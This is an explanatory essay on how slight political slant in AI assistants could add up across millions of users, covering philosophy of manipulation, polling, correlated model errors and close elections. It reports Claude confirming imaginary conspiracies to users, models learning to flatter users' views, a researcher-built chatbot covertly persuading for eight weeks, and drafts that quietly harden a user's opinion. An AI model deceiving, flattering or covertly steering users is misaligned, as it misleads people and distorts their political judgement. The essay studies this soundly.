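# The combined political influence of AI assistants used by millions of people

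## AI assistants as a source of political information

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, that answer questions in ordinary language. People use them mostly for work and practical matters, but also ask them about politics. For example, a voter might ask how a new tariff, a tax on imported goods, has affected prices. The answer might be accurate but start with figures on the higher cost of washing machines and mention the factory jobs that the tariff protects in only one sentence near the end. An equally accurate answer could put the jobs first. After reading the first answer, the voter might think slightly worse of the tariff. A million other people might ask about the tariff in the same month and receive answers with the same emphasis.

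The voter's conversation had no obvious fault. The assistant didn't lie or press the voter to agree, and a well-read friend might have put things in the same order. The influence is individually legitimate, meaning that it breaks no moral rule within a single conversation. The answers still have a slant, a consistent tendency to favour one political side through stance, emphasis, wording or selection. Suppose, as an invented figure, that one reader in 200 ends up opposing the tariff who would otherwise have supported it. No one could notice so small an effect in a conversation, but over a million conversations it comes to 5,000 people, all moved in the same direction after using the same company's product. Can influence that is acceptable in each conversation become illegitimate when added up over a whole population?

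### How an assistant arrives at its answer

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. This first stage of training is called pre-training. The text contains arguments from many political camps, and the model becomes able to continue any of them. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues reviewed existing measurements and reported that models that had only been pre-trained reflected a wide range of conservative and liberal opinion, broadly in line with their training data.

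A model's consistent way of answering comes from a later stage of training called fine-tuning. In a common form of fine-tuning, people compare several answers to the same question, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Whoever writes the guidelines for those comparisons determines much of the tariff answer, including how much room each side gets. Summerfield and colleagues point out that developers have to decide when a model should take a side and when it should lay out competing views. Some developers have asked the public for input. The comparisons can also unintentionally teach a model to agree with its users, because the people making them tend to reward answers that echo their own views.

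The provider of an AI assistant places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the voter's question. These can cover tone, the use of web search and the treatment of contested subjects. They are written in ordinary prose, and a company can change them without retraining the model. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by Princeton University researchers in the Algorithms+Elections Project, cites these instructions and the tools a model can use as reasons why consumer products differ substantially from the bare models that most auditors query through code.

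Web search is one of those tools, and an assistant might well use it to answer a question about current prices. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes 151,872 answers to common voter questions from seven products, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google's AI search summaries. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, about ten each. Outside publishers write most of what an assistant finds by searching, so some of the emphasis in the tariff answer may come from them. The provider still decides how the assistant searches and selects among the results.

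Memory differs from user to user. ChatGPT summarizes earlier conversations for use in later ones, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. With memory off, a model can often still see the user's name and approximate location. To find out how much memory affects answers, the Algorithms+Elections Project ran a field audit, a test of the answers real users receive in their own accounts. In the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races submitted each of a set of questions twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" Two AI models from different companies then rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing which answers had drawn on memory.

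Memory had a small effect, on average moving answers toward the user's own party. An answer with memory and one without it differed by about 0.1 points more on that scale than two answers without memory did. The raters found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the researchers saw no substantial differences in tone or in the sources cited. The slant seemed to lie in what the answers emphasised, as in the tariff case. The researchers call the analysis preliminary, and it covers only one product.

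The user's request also shapes the answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described a self-described liberal Democrat who wanted to stop the Republican candidate in the Los Angeles mayoral primary. She asked Claude for well-regarded progressive groups and strategic voting options. Claude linked to voter guides, described each race, and advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than City Council member Nithya Raman. Her request largely set the direction of this advice. The voter who asked about tariffs gave no direction, so the emphasis in that answer must have come from something other than the request.

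A provider can change an assistant's standing instructions for all users at once, and can do so faster than it can change any other part of the system. New fine-tuning reaches every user of a model when the provider switches them to the new version, and a change in the search settings also reaches everyone. All users share the same pre-training too, but repeating it is slow and expensive. Each user's memory has its own contents, though the provider writes the rules for how the assistant uses them. A preference or mistake in any of the shared parts therefore produces correlated influence, which is influence on many people that errs in the same direction because it has a common source. If a million people each asked a different friend about a tariff, the friends would not all begin with the same example.

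### How many people ask about politics

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Of these, 49% used AI chatbots, Pew's word for assistants, and 34% used them at least several times a week. In the summer of 2024, on a slightly different question, 33% had ever used one. ChatGPT was the most widely used in 2026 (44% of adults), followed by Gemini (24%), Copilot (17%), Meta AI (14%), Grok (8%) and Claude (6%). A change to ChatGPT alone can therefore alter the answers that more than 100 million American adults receive. The survey also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results. This is more than the share who use chatbots, so some people read AI answers without seeking them out.

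Most of this use has nothing to do with politics. In the same survey, 42% of adults used chatbots to search for information and 13% to get news. The news figure depends heavily on how the question is asked, and the 13% came from a yes-or-no question. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew survey from August 2026 that used a scale instead: 3% of adults got news from chatbots often, 12% sometimes, 20% rarely and 65% never. The share is therefore 3%, 15% or 35%, depending on which answers are counted. Growth over the six months between the surveys does not explain the gap, because 25% had already chosen an answer other than "never" on the same scale in 2025. According to Mediaite's *Overhyped?*, when Pew asked in December 2025 where people turn first for breaking news, 1% named chatbots and 36% named their preferred news organisation.

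Estimates of the share of US adults who use AI for election information also vary widely, from 8% to 40%. The 8% comes from *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). In mid-October 2026, Pew asked 5,273 adults whether they were using chatbots for information related to the 2026 elections. This narrow question covered only chatbots and only that year's elections, and it left out anyone who intended to ask a chatbot in the final week.

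*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 21% of 2,140 adults polled in late September said they had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot. The poll was by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Its question combines past and planned use. It also uses the word "AI" where Pew uses "chatbots", so a person who had only read a search summary could reasonably say yes.

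The two polls can be compared more closely on the choice of a candidate. According to Labow, 10% of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), a news report on the Pew survey, reports that 40% of those using chatbots for election information wanted suggestions about how to choose, or about 3% of all adults. The questions are not identical, but much of the gap is probably because the 10% includes people who only planned to use AI, and not everyone carries out such plans.

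The 40% estimate comes from the National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC) and the Carter Center. The Algorithms+Elections Project compares it with Pew's 8% to show how much the results depend on how the question is asked, but it doesn't quote the question behind the 40%, so the reason for the high figure can only be inferred. A broad question would be enough to produce it. In Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, a poll from spring 2026, roughly 56% of adults said they never use chatbots to inform themselves about politics, which leaves about 44% who do so at least occasionally, on any political subject rather than elections alone.

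Some of the confusion comes from percentages that refer to different groups. Pew's 8% of adults and 15% of chatbot users are the same people. A May 2026 poll by the firm Change Research, described in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, also found 15%, but this was the share of registered voters who said they were very or somewhat likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates. A photo caption in an NPR story by McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, mistakenly states that 42% of chatbot users search for information with them. In Pew's tables, 42% is the share of all adults, and the share of users is 86%.

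People mostly ask AI assistants for factual political information. Among those using chatbots for the 2026 elections, 76% wanted to know candidates' positions and 71% wanted to check something they had heard or read elsewhere.

None of these polls measures reach, the share of a population that receives politically relevant answers from an assistant in a given period. The voter in the opening case, who asked about prices, could truthfully tell a pollster that they do not use chatbots for election information. Pew's 8%, or about 20 million people, is the best of these figures for deliberate use in the last weeks of a campaign, but it probably underestimates reach.

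### Terms for measuring an effect

The number of people who get political information from AI assistants shows how many could have changed their minds, but only experiments can show whether they did. Reports of these experiments use a few statistical terms.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage point | The plain difference between two percentages | Interest on a loan that goes from 4% to 5% rises by one percentage point, though the borrower pays a quarter more interest |
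| Standard deviation (SD) | A typical distance between individual values and their average | Men's heights have an SD of about 7 centimetres, so 0.1 SD is 7 millimetres |
| Randomised experiment | A test in which chance alone decides who receives the thing under study | A gardener tosses a coin for each tomato plant to decide whether it gets fertiliser |
| Control group | The participants who do not receive it and serve as the comparison | The tomato plants without fertiliser |
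| Confidence interval | A range around an estimate that allows for the play of chance; the usual 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100 | Someone weighs a suitcase several times on an unsteady scale and reports 21 to 23 kilos |

The share of Americans who get news from chatbots at least sometimes rose from 9% to 15%, an increase of six percentage points, or two thirds. Pew's October survey has a margin of error of plus or minus 1.5 points for all adults, so its 8% figure could be anything from about 6.5% to 9.5%. The margin is 5.7 points for the 427 respondents who were using chatbots for election information, so the 76% of them who wanted candidates' positions could be anything from about 70% to 82%.

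Experimenters have to assign use of the assistant at random because people who choose to use one differ from people who do not. In the October survey, 11% of adults under 50 were using chatbots for election information, against 4% of those aged 50 and over. Simply comparing the opinions of users and non-users would therefore attribute some of the effect of age to the assistant. Experimenters want to know the effect per person, which is the average difference, including its direction, between the views of people the assistant reached and the views they would have held without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so experimenters use the control group's average as an estimate.

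The field audit's effect of 0.1 points is well established but small. It equals 0.12 standard deviations, which in men's heights would be about 8 millimetres. The researchers put the probability of so large a difference arising by chance alone at less than one in a thousand.

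## What makes influence in a single conversation legitimate

An assistant can change a voter's view of a tariff by giving reasons, by arranging accurate facts so that some stand out, or by saying something false. Philosophers largely agree that giving someone good reasons is acceptable and that lying to them normally isn't. They disagree about many of the methods in between, including how accurate information is ordered and emphasized.

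### Persuasion, nudging, deception and manipulation

Rational persuasion means changing someone's mind by giving them reasons. McKenna, in *Sophistry on Steroids?*, quotes a definition by the philosophers Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas. Under this definition, one person rationally persuades another if they intentionally bring the other to adopt an attitude solely by giving reasons for it, and the other adopts it because they recognise some of those reasons. A neighbour who convinces the voter with price data meets this definition.

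A definition that requires intent fits an assistant less well, because a program may have no intentions. McKenna looks instead at the intentions of whoever supplies the technology. *Artificial Influence* (2023) drops the requirement and defines AI persuasion as any process by which an AI system alters its users' beliefs. That definition is convenient for measuring effects, but it also covers false statements, so it can't separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence.

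A nudge is a change in presentation that makes one view or choice more likely without removing any option. The term comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Their definition, which Dung (2025) quotes in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, covers behaviour rather than views and excludes significant changes to economic incentives, so a tax on sweets is not a nudge. A cafeteria nudges its customers towards fruit by putting it at eye level. The tariff answer is similar because it includes both prices and jobs but puts prices first.

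Deceiving someone means tricking them into a false belief. An assistant that makes up a price figure also leaves its reader with a false belief, whether or not a program can trick anyone.

Manipulation is harder to define. *Manipulation in Politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes it as a means of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. Persuasion does that too, so a full definition has to include what is wrong with the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most proposed definitions into three groups, which treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure that falls short of coercion.

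Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) give an influential account of manipulation on online platforms in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in ways people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. In their view, its deepest harm is to autonomy, a person's ability to decide for themselves. The main difficulty for this account is that nagging and guilt trips are visible, yet most people would still call them manipulative.

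Noggle's more recent "Mistake Account" covers those cases by defining manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a false belief, an emotion that doesn't suit the situation, or too much attention to something of little relevance. It can also be a choice against one's own better judgement, which is how Noggle explains giving in to nagging. Critics doubt that pressure always works by inducing a mistake.

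### Whether framing is already manipulation

Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when a surgeon says that 90% of patients survive it than when the surgeon says that 10% die, though the risk is the same. If manipulation is hidden influence, a surgeon who uses the survival figure to get a yes is probably manipulating the patient, who won't notice the effect of the wording. On the Mistake Account, the answer depends on whether the wording leads the patient into an error, such as underrating the danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no consensus on which psychological mechanisms make a nudge manipulative.

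*The Ethics of Nudge* (Bovens, 2008) describes car buyers who readily add an expensive radio but would never spend the same money on the same radio a day later. When someone points this out, they typically try to be more consistent. Bovens concludes that they had been acting on a rule they don't endorse, so their choice was less than fully autonomous. Nudges of this kind "typically work better in the dark". The tariff answer can be tested the same way, by asking whether the reader's opinion would change back on learning that the order of the facts had helped to form it.

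*Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* argues that well-designed nudges present reasons to mental mechanisms that exist to respond to them, and so do not bypass reasoning. A reader who gives extra weight to the first item in an answer might be reasoning sensibly, since writers usually put important things first. *Nudges in a post-truth world* describes nudges that make people more responsive to genuine evidence, for example by presenting it through a source the audience won't immediately dismiss. It also notes the objection that evidence has the same weight whatever its source, so choosing the source still bypasses deliberation.

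A nudge may do harm even if the people it influences reason well. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer (2023) accepts that many of the mental shortcuts nudges use are good rules, but points out that a designer can use them to steer people toward the designer's own ends. For example, anyone who controls the order of items in an answer can exploit the sensible habit of taking the first one seriously.

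Defenders of nudging often reply that some framing is unavoidable, because a surgeon has to say one of the two numbers first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but a man on his way to a job interview still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out of the door. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* similarly argues that governments take on responsibilities when they intentionally intervene in people's lives. These replies succeed against deliberate framing, but they don't address accidental framing, and the emphasis in an assistant's answer may well be accidental. The philosopher Michael Klenk defines manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which someone influences others without caring whether the method shows them any reasons. By that standard, a company that never checked what its assistant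 emphasised could be at fault without having planned anything.

### A test for one conversation

A practical test can leave open which definition is right if it is strict enough that any influence that passes would be acceptable under most of these accounts. By such a test, an assistant's influence in one conversation is individually legitimate if what it says is true, bears on the question, leaves the user able to weigh and reject it, serves no hidden purpose, and is the kind of help the user asked for. An answer that fails the test needs a justification but is not automatically wrong, since most philosophers accept that even manipulation can be justified, for instance to learn where a terrorist has hidden a bomb.

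Truth is on the list because people cannot decide well from false beliefs, even when they decide freely. But this condition is not enough, because a selection of true statements can mislead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even purely informational nudges might manipulate people through the choice of what to include. For example, an answer about the tariff could mislead by leaving out the factory jobs, even if every sentence in it were true.

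Requiring relevance helps keep an answer from drawing attention to the wrong thing. A candidate's divorce may be a fact, but it doesn't help someone asking about the candidate's tax plan. But in politics, people often disagree about what is relevant. The voter asked about prices, so figures on washing machines plainly belong in the answer. A supporter of the tariff would say that nobody can judge those prices fairly without considering the jobs too.

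The user must be able to weigh and reject what the assistant says, because otherwise the assistant is in effect deciding for them. Some advocates of nudging likewise require nudges to be easy to resist. But being able to resist is a weak requirement, because someone reading an answer on a phone between two meetings probably won't question any of it, even though they could.

The ban on hidden purposes protects people from serving someone else's ends without knowing it. Bovens requires that a watchful person could in principle recognise each separate use of a nudge. A general announcement is not enough, because a government could also announce that it uses subliminal images, which nobody can detect as they flash by. A cafeteria's display of fruit meets the condition easily because the fruit is in plain view. Recognising a nudge is different from being able to resist it, and De Marco and Douglas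 argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that a nudge can be easy to resist without being transparent. Transparency is also the hardest condition to apply to assistants. If nobody intended an answer's emphasis, there is no purpose to hide, and the answer passes however lopsided it is. Even a watchful reader sees only that this answer began with prices, and can't tell whether the assistant begins that way for everyone.

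Finally, a request matters because people have less reason to object to influence they chose. Bovens gives the example of someone who picks a partner partly because the partner will arrange the fridge to favour healthy food. But requiring a request in every case would forbid some useful advice. A user who asks for the address of a polling station would probably be glad to hear that registration closes tomorrow.

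### Four cases

The table applies the test to four common exchanges, on the assumption that the assistant gets its facts right.

| Case | True | Relevant | Can be rejected | No hidden purpose | Requested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate summary with a mild emphasis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if nobody planned the emphasis | Yes | Passes |
| "Polished" post that comes back more emphatic | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
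| Answer to "who should I vote for?" | Yes, for the facts | Yes | Only if it gives reasons | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Argument for one side, written on request | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Passes |

The summary is legitimate because the reader can see what comes first and can ask for the other side. The same words would be illegitimate if someone at the company had chosen the emphasis to turn readers against the tariff, so legitimacy can depend on facts outside the conversation.

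Suppose a user writes that the tariff "has probably cost more than it was worth", asks for a polished version, and gets back a post that calls the tariff a disaster for families. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a busy person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a plan to clear a forest. The person understands the facts and knows what they value, but if the draft misstates their position, their action no longer matches it. The user in the tariff example saw the post and chose to publish it, but they had asked only for better prose and, if they read quickly, could easily have missed that the opinion was now stronger. The change also affects the post's readers, who hadn't asked the assistant for anything. The assistant could avoid most of the problem by pointing out that it had made the wording stronger.

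A voter who asks whom to vote for has requested a recommendation, but people dispute whether an assistant should supply the value judgement that a vote involves. Sharma and colleagues think an assistant should ideally help users clarify their own values and offer several perspectives. The Los Angeles voter who wanted to stop the Republican candidate had already stated her aim, so Claude's advice to vote for Karen Bass was mostly about how to achieve it. Giving only a name to someone who had stated no aims would be much harder to defend, because that person would have no reasons to weigh.

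The argument written on request has by far the strongest slant of the four, but it is the most clearly legitimate because the user asked for one side and knows that the other is missing. The strength of a slant is therefore a poor guide to whether an answer is legitimate.

### Slight and common influence, severe and rare influence

In all four cases the assistant has a modest influence on someone who remains in charge of their own opinions. Sharma and colleagues looked for much more harmful influence, using privacy-preserving software to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from a single week in December 2025. They count an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes a person's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mainly measured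 the potential for disempowerment.

One AI model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating, which is a fairly lenient standard on a four-level scale.

Anthropic, which makes Claude, found severe potential in only about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70. In some of the severe cases, Claude told users, with words such as "CONFIRMED", that relatives or intelligence services were conspiring against them. There were also signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% they had taken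 a step that seemed at odds with their values, such as sending a message Claude drafted and regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because few people return to a chat to report a regret.

Confirming an imaginary conspiracy fails the test on truth alone. But the users had usually asked for such answers, with questions like "am I wrong?", and Anthropic stresses that they "are not being passively manipulated". Neither a user's request for an answer nor their approval of it guarantees that the answer is harmless. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential received more thumbs-up than average. Ratings fell below average where users showed signs of having acted against their values, but stayed favourable where users had adopted false beliefs and acted on them.

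Sharma and colleagues estimate that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. Each could seriously damage someone's life. But their political effects probably go in many directions, since one user comes to believe in a police plot and another in a personal mission from God. The mild emphasis in the tariff answers pushes everyone in the same direction.

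Reading transcripts one at a time, as the rating model did, works reasonably well for finding severe cases but poorly for finding a slight slant. The rating scale lists biased information as a sign of moderate potential, so the model might catch a plainly one-sided answer, but it would probably give a rating of "none" to an accurate answer that began with washing machines. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) lists three worries about AI influence: that it bypasses people's reason or deceives them, that it has lost touch with the truth, and that it shifts the balance of political support undemocratically. A single transcript can give evidence of the first two, but a shift in political support shows up only across many conversations.

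An influence this slight can still be illegitimate. Nudges in general seem weaker than researchers once believed. Dung cites a comparison in which nudges in published academic studies changed behaviour by 8.7 percentage points on average, while 126 trials by two large American nudge units, including trials that were never published, averaged 1.4 points. Dung argues that this makes nudging harder to justify, because the benefits shrink along with the effect while objections such as a lack of transparency remain about as strong. A company that secretly arranged its answers to turn voters against a tariff could not excuse itself by pointing out that few of them changed their minds. If nobody arranged anything, each conversation passes the test, and any remaining objection has to concern the combined effect of the conversations.

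## When small influences add up and when they cancel

The slight emphasis in the tariff answers could add up in three ways. Many readers could each shift their views a little, one reader could shift further with every conversation, or a reader could see the same lean in answers about tariffs, taxes and housing and come to prefer a different party. In each case, the total effect can grow, cancel out or level off, though for different reasons.

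### Adding up over people

Influences on different people add up when they point in the same direction. If half of an assistant's answers make readers a little more hostile to a tariff and the other half make them a little friendlier to it, many people's views shift but the average hardly moves. The combined effect is also limited, because an assistant can't reach more than the whole population and can't turn people against a tariff they already oppose.

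Suppose a million people each ask a different friend about the tariff. The friends are fair on average, but each one typically pushes the listener's support up or down by 1 point on a 100-point scale. If these errors are independent, meaning that knowing one friend's error doesn't help predict another's, most of them cancel. The typical error in the average of N independent influences is the individual error divided by the square root of N, so the listeners' average support ends up off by about 0.001 points. If the million people instead ask copies of one adviser, and every copy makes the same 1-point error, their average support ends up off by a full point. That is a thousand times larger, even though the typical error in each conversation is the same size as before.

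Assistants fall somewhere between these extremes, because their answers vary from user to user but have a common source. Statisticians measure the overlap with r, the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. If σ² is the variance of one person's error (its standard deviation squared), the variance of the average over N people is σ²(1 + (N − 1)r)/N. For n independent influences it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the effective number of independent influences:

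effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula, which goes back to the statistician Leslie Kish, to panels of AI models. For an assistant with 100 million users, the formula gives the following results.

| Correlation between errors (r) | Effective number of influences | Typical error of the average, if one person's is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
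| 0 | 100 million | 0.0001 points |
| 0.0001 | about 10,000 | 0.01 points |
| 0.01 | about 100 | 0.1 points |
| 0.39 | about 2.6 | 0.62 points |
| 1 | 1 | 1 point |

A correlation of 0.01 would be nearly impossible to spot by comparing two users' answers. At that correlation, one hundredth of the variance in the errors comes from the common source. Averaging over a large population cancels the rest but leaves that hundredth, so the effective number of independent errors cannot exceed 1/r, or 100 in this case, however many users the assistant gains.

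The value 0.01 is only an illustration. The effective number measures how far random errors can cancel out, not how many people changed their minds. The calculation also assumes that the shared error could have gone either way. But once a company has released a model with a particular slant, the full slant remains in the average.

Different companies' models make many of the same mistakes, so using several assistants may not protect people from a shared error. Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine amounted to only 2.2 independent votes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on wrong answers if they share a developer or a design, or if they are more accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question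 wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

Those tests had correct answers, so political slant may behave differently. The closest political evidence comes from Switzerland, where Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave models a questionnaire that members of parliament had also answered. The leading models from 19 families were more alike in their answers (92.3% on a similarity scale) than politicians within a single party (88.6%).

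Human advisers are not fully independent either, since friends watch the same news and repeat one another's arguments. When Kohli applied the same measure to human annotators, they provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the set of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that adding sources soon stops helping if their errors overlap. A million friends are therefore equivalent to far fewer than a million independent advisers, though probably to more than a million copies of one assistant would be.

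### Adding up over one person's conversations

Psychologists disagree about whether small effects on a person build up with repetition. The classic argument that they do comes from Robert Abelson, who in 1985 calculated how well a baseball player's batting average predicts success in a single turn at bat. The correlation was only 0.056. But a player bats about 550 times in a season, and if skill stays constant while luck varies independently, the correlation between skill and the season's results is about 0.8. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, extend the argument to everyday life, where a small advantage in each social encounter could soon make someone noticeably more popular. They also apply it to persuasion, arguing that if two television advertisements differ in effectiveness by a correlation of 0.05, the choice between them matters when 30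 million people will watch.

Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, object that psychologists have begun to treat every effect as important. They looked at 48 citations of another paper defending small effects and found that 31 used it to justify the importance of some result, while none of the citing articles considered a counterargument. Repetition can strengthen an effect, but people also get used to a stimulus, push back against it or return to their usual state. Anvari and colleagues want anyone who claims that an effect will grow to name the mechanisms that could amplify or counteract it and explain why the amplifying ones should be stronger. Funder and Ozer had already listed habituation among the reasons effects may fail to accumulate, so the dispute is largely about who has to supply the evidence.

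*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* goes further and argues that psychological research is unlikely to meet Abelson's assumptions. Small departures from them can greatly change the long-term effect, which may be smaller than that of a single occasion even without habituation.

The critics have the better argument about repeated conversations. Every extra hit adds to a baseball player's season total, but a person's opinion of a tariff is not the sum of everything they have read about it. Elections do count votes, so we can add up influence across people without a theory of how opinions build up inside one person. Funder and Ozer's advertisement, which reaches many people, is therefore a safer example than their account of popularity.

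Repeated influence can level off if part of the effect fades between conversations. Suppose each conversation moves a reader by 1 point, and 40% of the total shift so far survives until the next one. The reader has moved 1 point after one conversation, 1.4 after two and 1.56 after three, but never gets past 1.67. In general, the limit is d/(1 − p), where d is the effect of one conversation and p is the fraction that survives. If 90% survived, the limit would be 10 points, so the limit depends heavily on how quickly the effect fades and how often the reader comes back.

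Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested repeated exposure directly in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a chatbot they had built. For a randomly chosen group, the chatbot spent eight weeks quietly arguing against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Weekly surveys showed no clear effect in any week and no upward trend, and by the end views had shifted by 0.034 standard deviations. Participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for persuasion had an average of 1.87 conversations in which the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

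This is evidence against rapid accumulation, but not a strong test of it. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, usually in a few sentences. A heavy user who discusses politics every day could get many times that exposure. The effect was larger among people whose conversations gave the chatbot a chance to make the argument within a day of the final survey than among those whose conversations did so within a week (0.099 against 0.059 standard deviations). A shift that fades between conversations would produce this pattern, but Velez and colleagues warn that the comparison was not randomised.

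### Adding up over issues

Voters usually choose a party or a candidate, so slants on separate issues can combine. If an assistant's emphasis favours the left on tariffs, taxes and housing, a reader who asks about all three gets three small pushes towards the same party. One of the studies Barmettler reviews found a mixture of slants, towards the left on welfare and towards the right on crime. These pushes partly cancel for a reader who asks about both, but a reader who cares far more about one issue than the other may still be pushed towards one party.

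Whether slants cancel also depends on the scale used to measure them. Barmettler asked models to vote on 48 real Swiss referendums. Grok voted no on 94% of them and a Mistral model on 83%, with no significant difference between progressive and conservative proposals. These votes largely offset one another on a left-right scale, but nearly all of them favor the status quo over change.

The combined effect of pushes on different issues levels off because each voter has only one vote in a given contest. Once a push on tariffs has won a voter over to a party, a push on housing gains that party no extra vote, though it may make the voter harder to win back.

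### From a slight slant to an election result

A simple formula links one conversation to a whole population:

net shift = reach × effect per person × persistence × network amplification

The net shift is the change in a population's average view that remains after opposite influences have cancelled. Persistence is the fraction of a change in view that remains when people make a decision, such as a vote. Network amplification is the final shift in average opinion, after people have influenced one another, divided by the slant first introduced. It is 1 if their conversations neither spread nor dampen the shift.

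Suppose an assistant gives political answers to 20% of a country's 150 million voters, or 30 million people. If the answers move support for one side by 1 percentage point among those people, 300,000 of them switch. If 40% of the change lasts until election day, 120,000 vote for their new side. With no amplification, the net shift among all voters is 0.20 × 1 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.08 percentage points.

Each voter who switches takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap between them changes by 0.16 points, twice the net shift. The table compares this change with some close American results, assuming the shift is the same everywhere. *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (Skinner, 2026) reports the gap in Minnesota's 1st District before a recount. The attorney general results come from the unofficial tallies in The Green Papers' *2026 Close Contests Summary*, which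 also shows that about 300,000 people voted in a typical close House race.

| Contest | Actual margin in votes | Change in margin from a 0.08-point shift | Enough to reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa's 2nd House district, 2020 | 6 | about 630 | Yes |
| Minnesota's 1st House district, 2026 | 324 | about 480 | Yes |
| Wisconsin, presidential election, 2000 | 5,708 | about 4,200 | No |
| Iowa attorney general, 2026 | 23,692 | about 2,100 | No |
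| Florida attorney general, 2026 | 151,877 | about 13,100 | No |

Of the 120,000 people who would switch nationally, only about 6,600 would be voting in Florida, too few to reverse the result there even though each switch changes the margin by two votes. A shift of 0.08 points changes the outcome only in near ties, and only if it favours the side that would otherwise lose. Depending on the place, between 1 in 40 and 1 in 500 elections end with a margin below 0.1 points. Across thousands of contests, some will always be that close. According to Political Wire's *Recounts Find Four Who Won by a Single Vote* (2026), four members of New Hampshire's House won by one vote that November. Such a small shift is usually less likely to change which party controls a legislature. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the US House in 2026, so they would have kept their majority even if a handful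 of those districts had gone the other way.

The formula multiplies its inputs, so doubling any one of them doubles the result. But the inputs differ in how far each could plausibly be from its value in the example.

| Input | Value in the example | Net shift with a low value | Net shift with a high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 20% | 0.03 points at 8% | 0.16 points at 40% |
| Effect per person | 1 point | 0 points at 0 | 1.68 points at 21 points |
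| Persistence | 0.4 | 0.02 points at 0.1 | 0.12 points at 0.6 |
| Network amplification | 1 | 0.04 points at 0.5 | 0.16 points at 2 |

The values for reach are the lowest and highest polling estimates of how many Americans use AI for election information. The 21 points come from the experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which some participants had one openly persuasive conversation. The 0.6 is roughly the fraction of an effect that remained after three weeks in a side test. The low value for persistence and both values for amplification are invented.

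The effect per person matters most because it has by far the widest range and can be negative. Reach and persistence have natural limits. Even if the assistant reached every voter and nobody's view drifted back, an effect of 1 point would give a net shift of only 1 point. An effect of 21 points would move about 2.5 million voters, but only if everyone reached had a conversation designed to persuade them.

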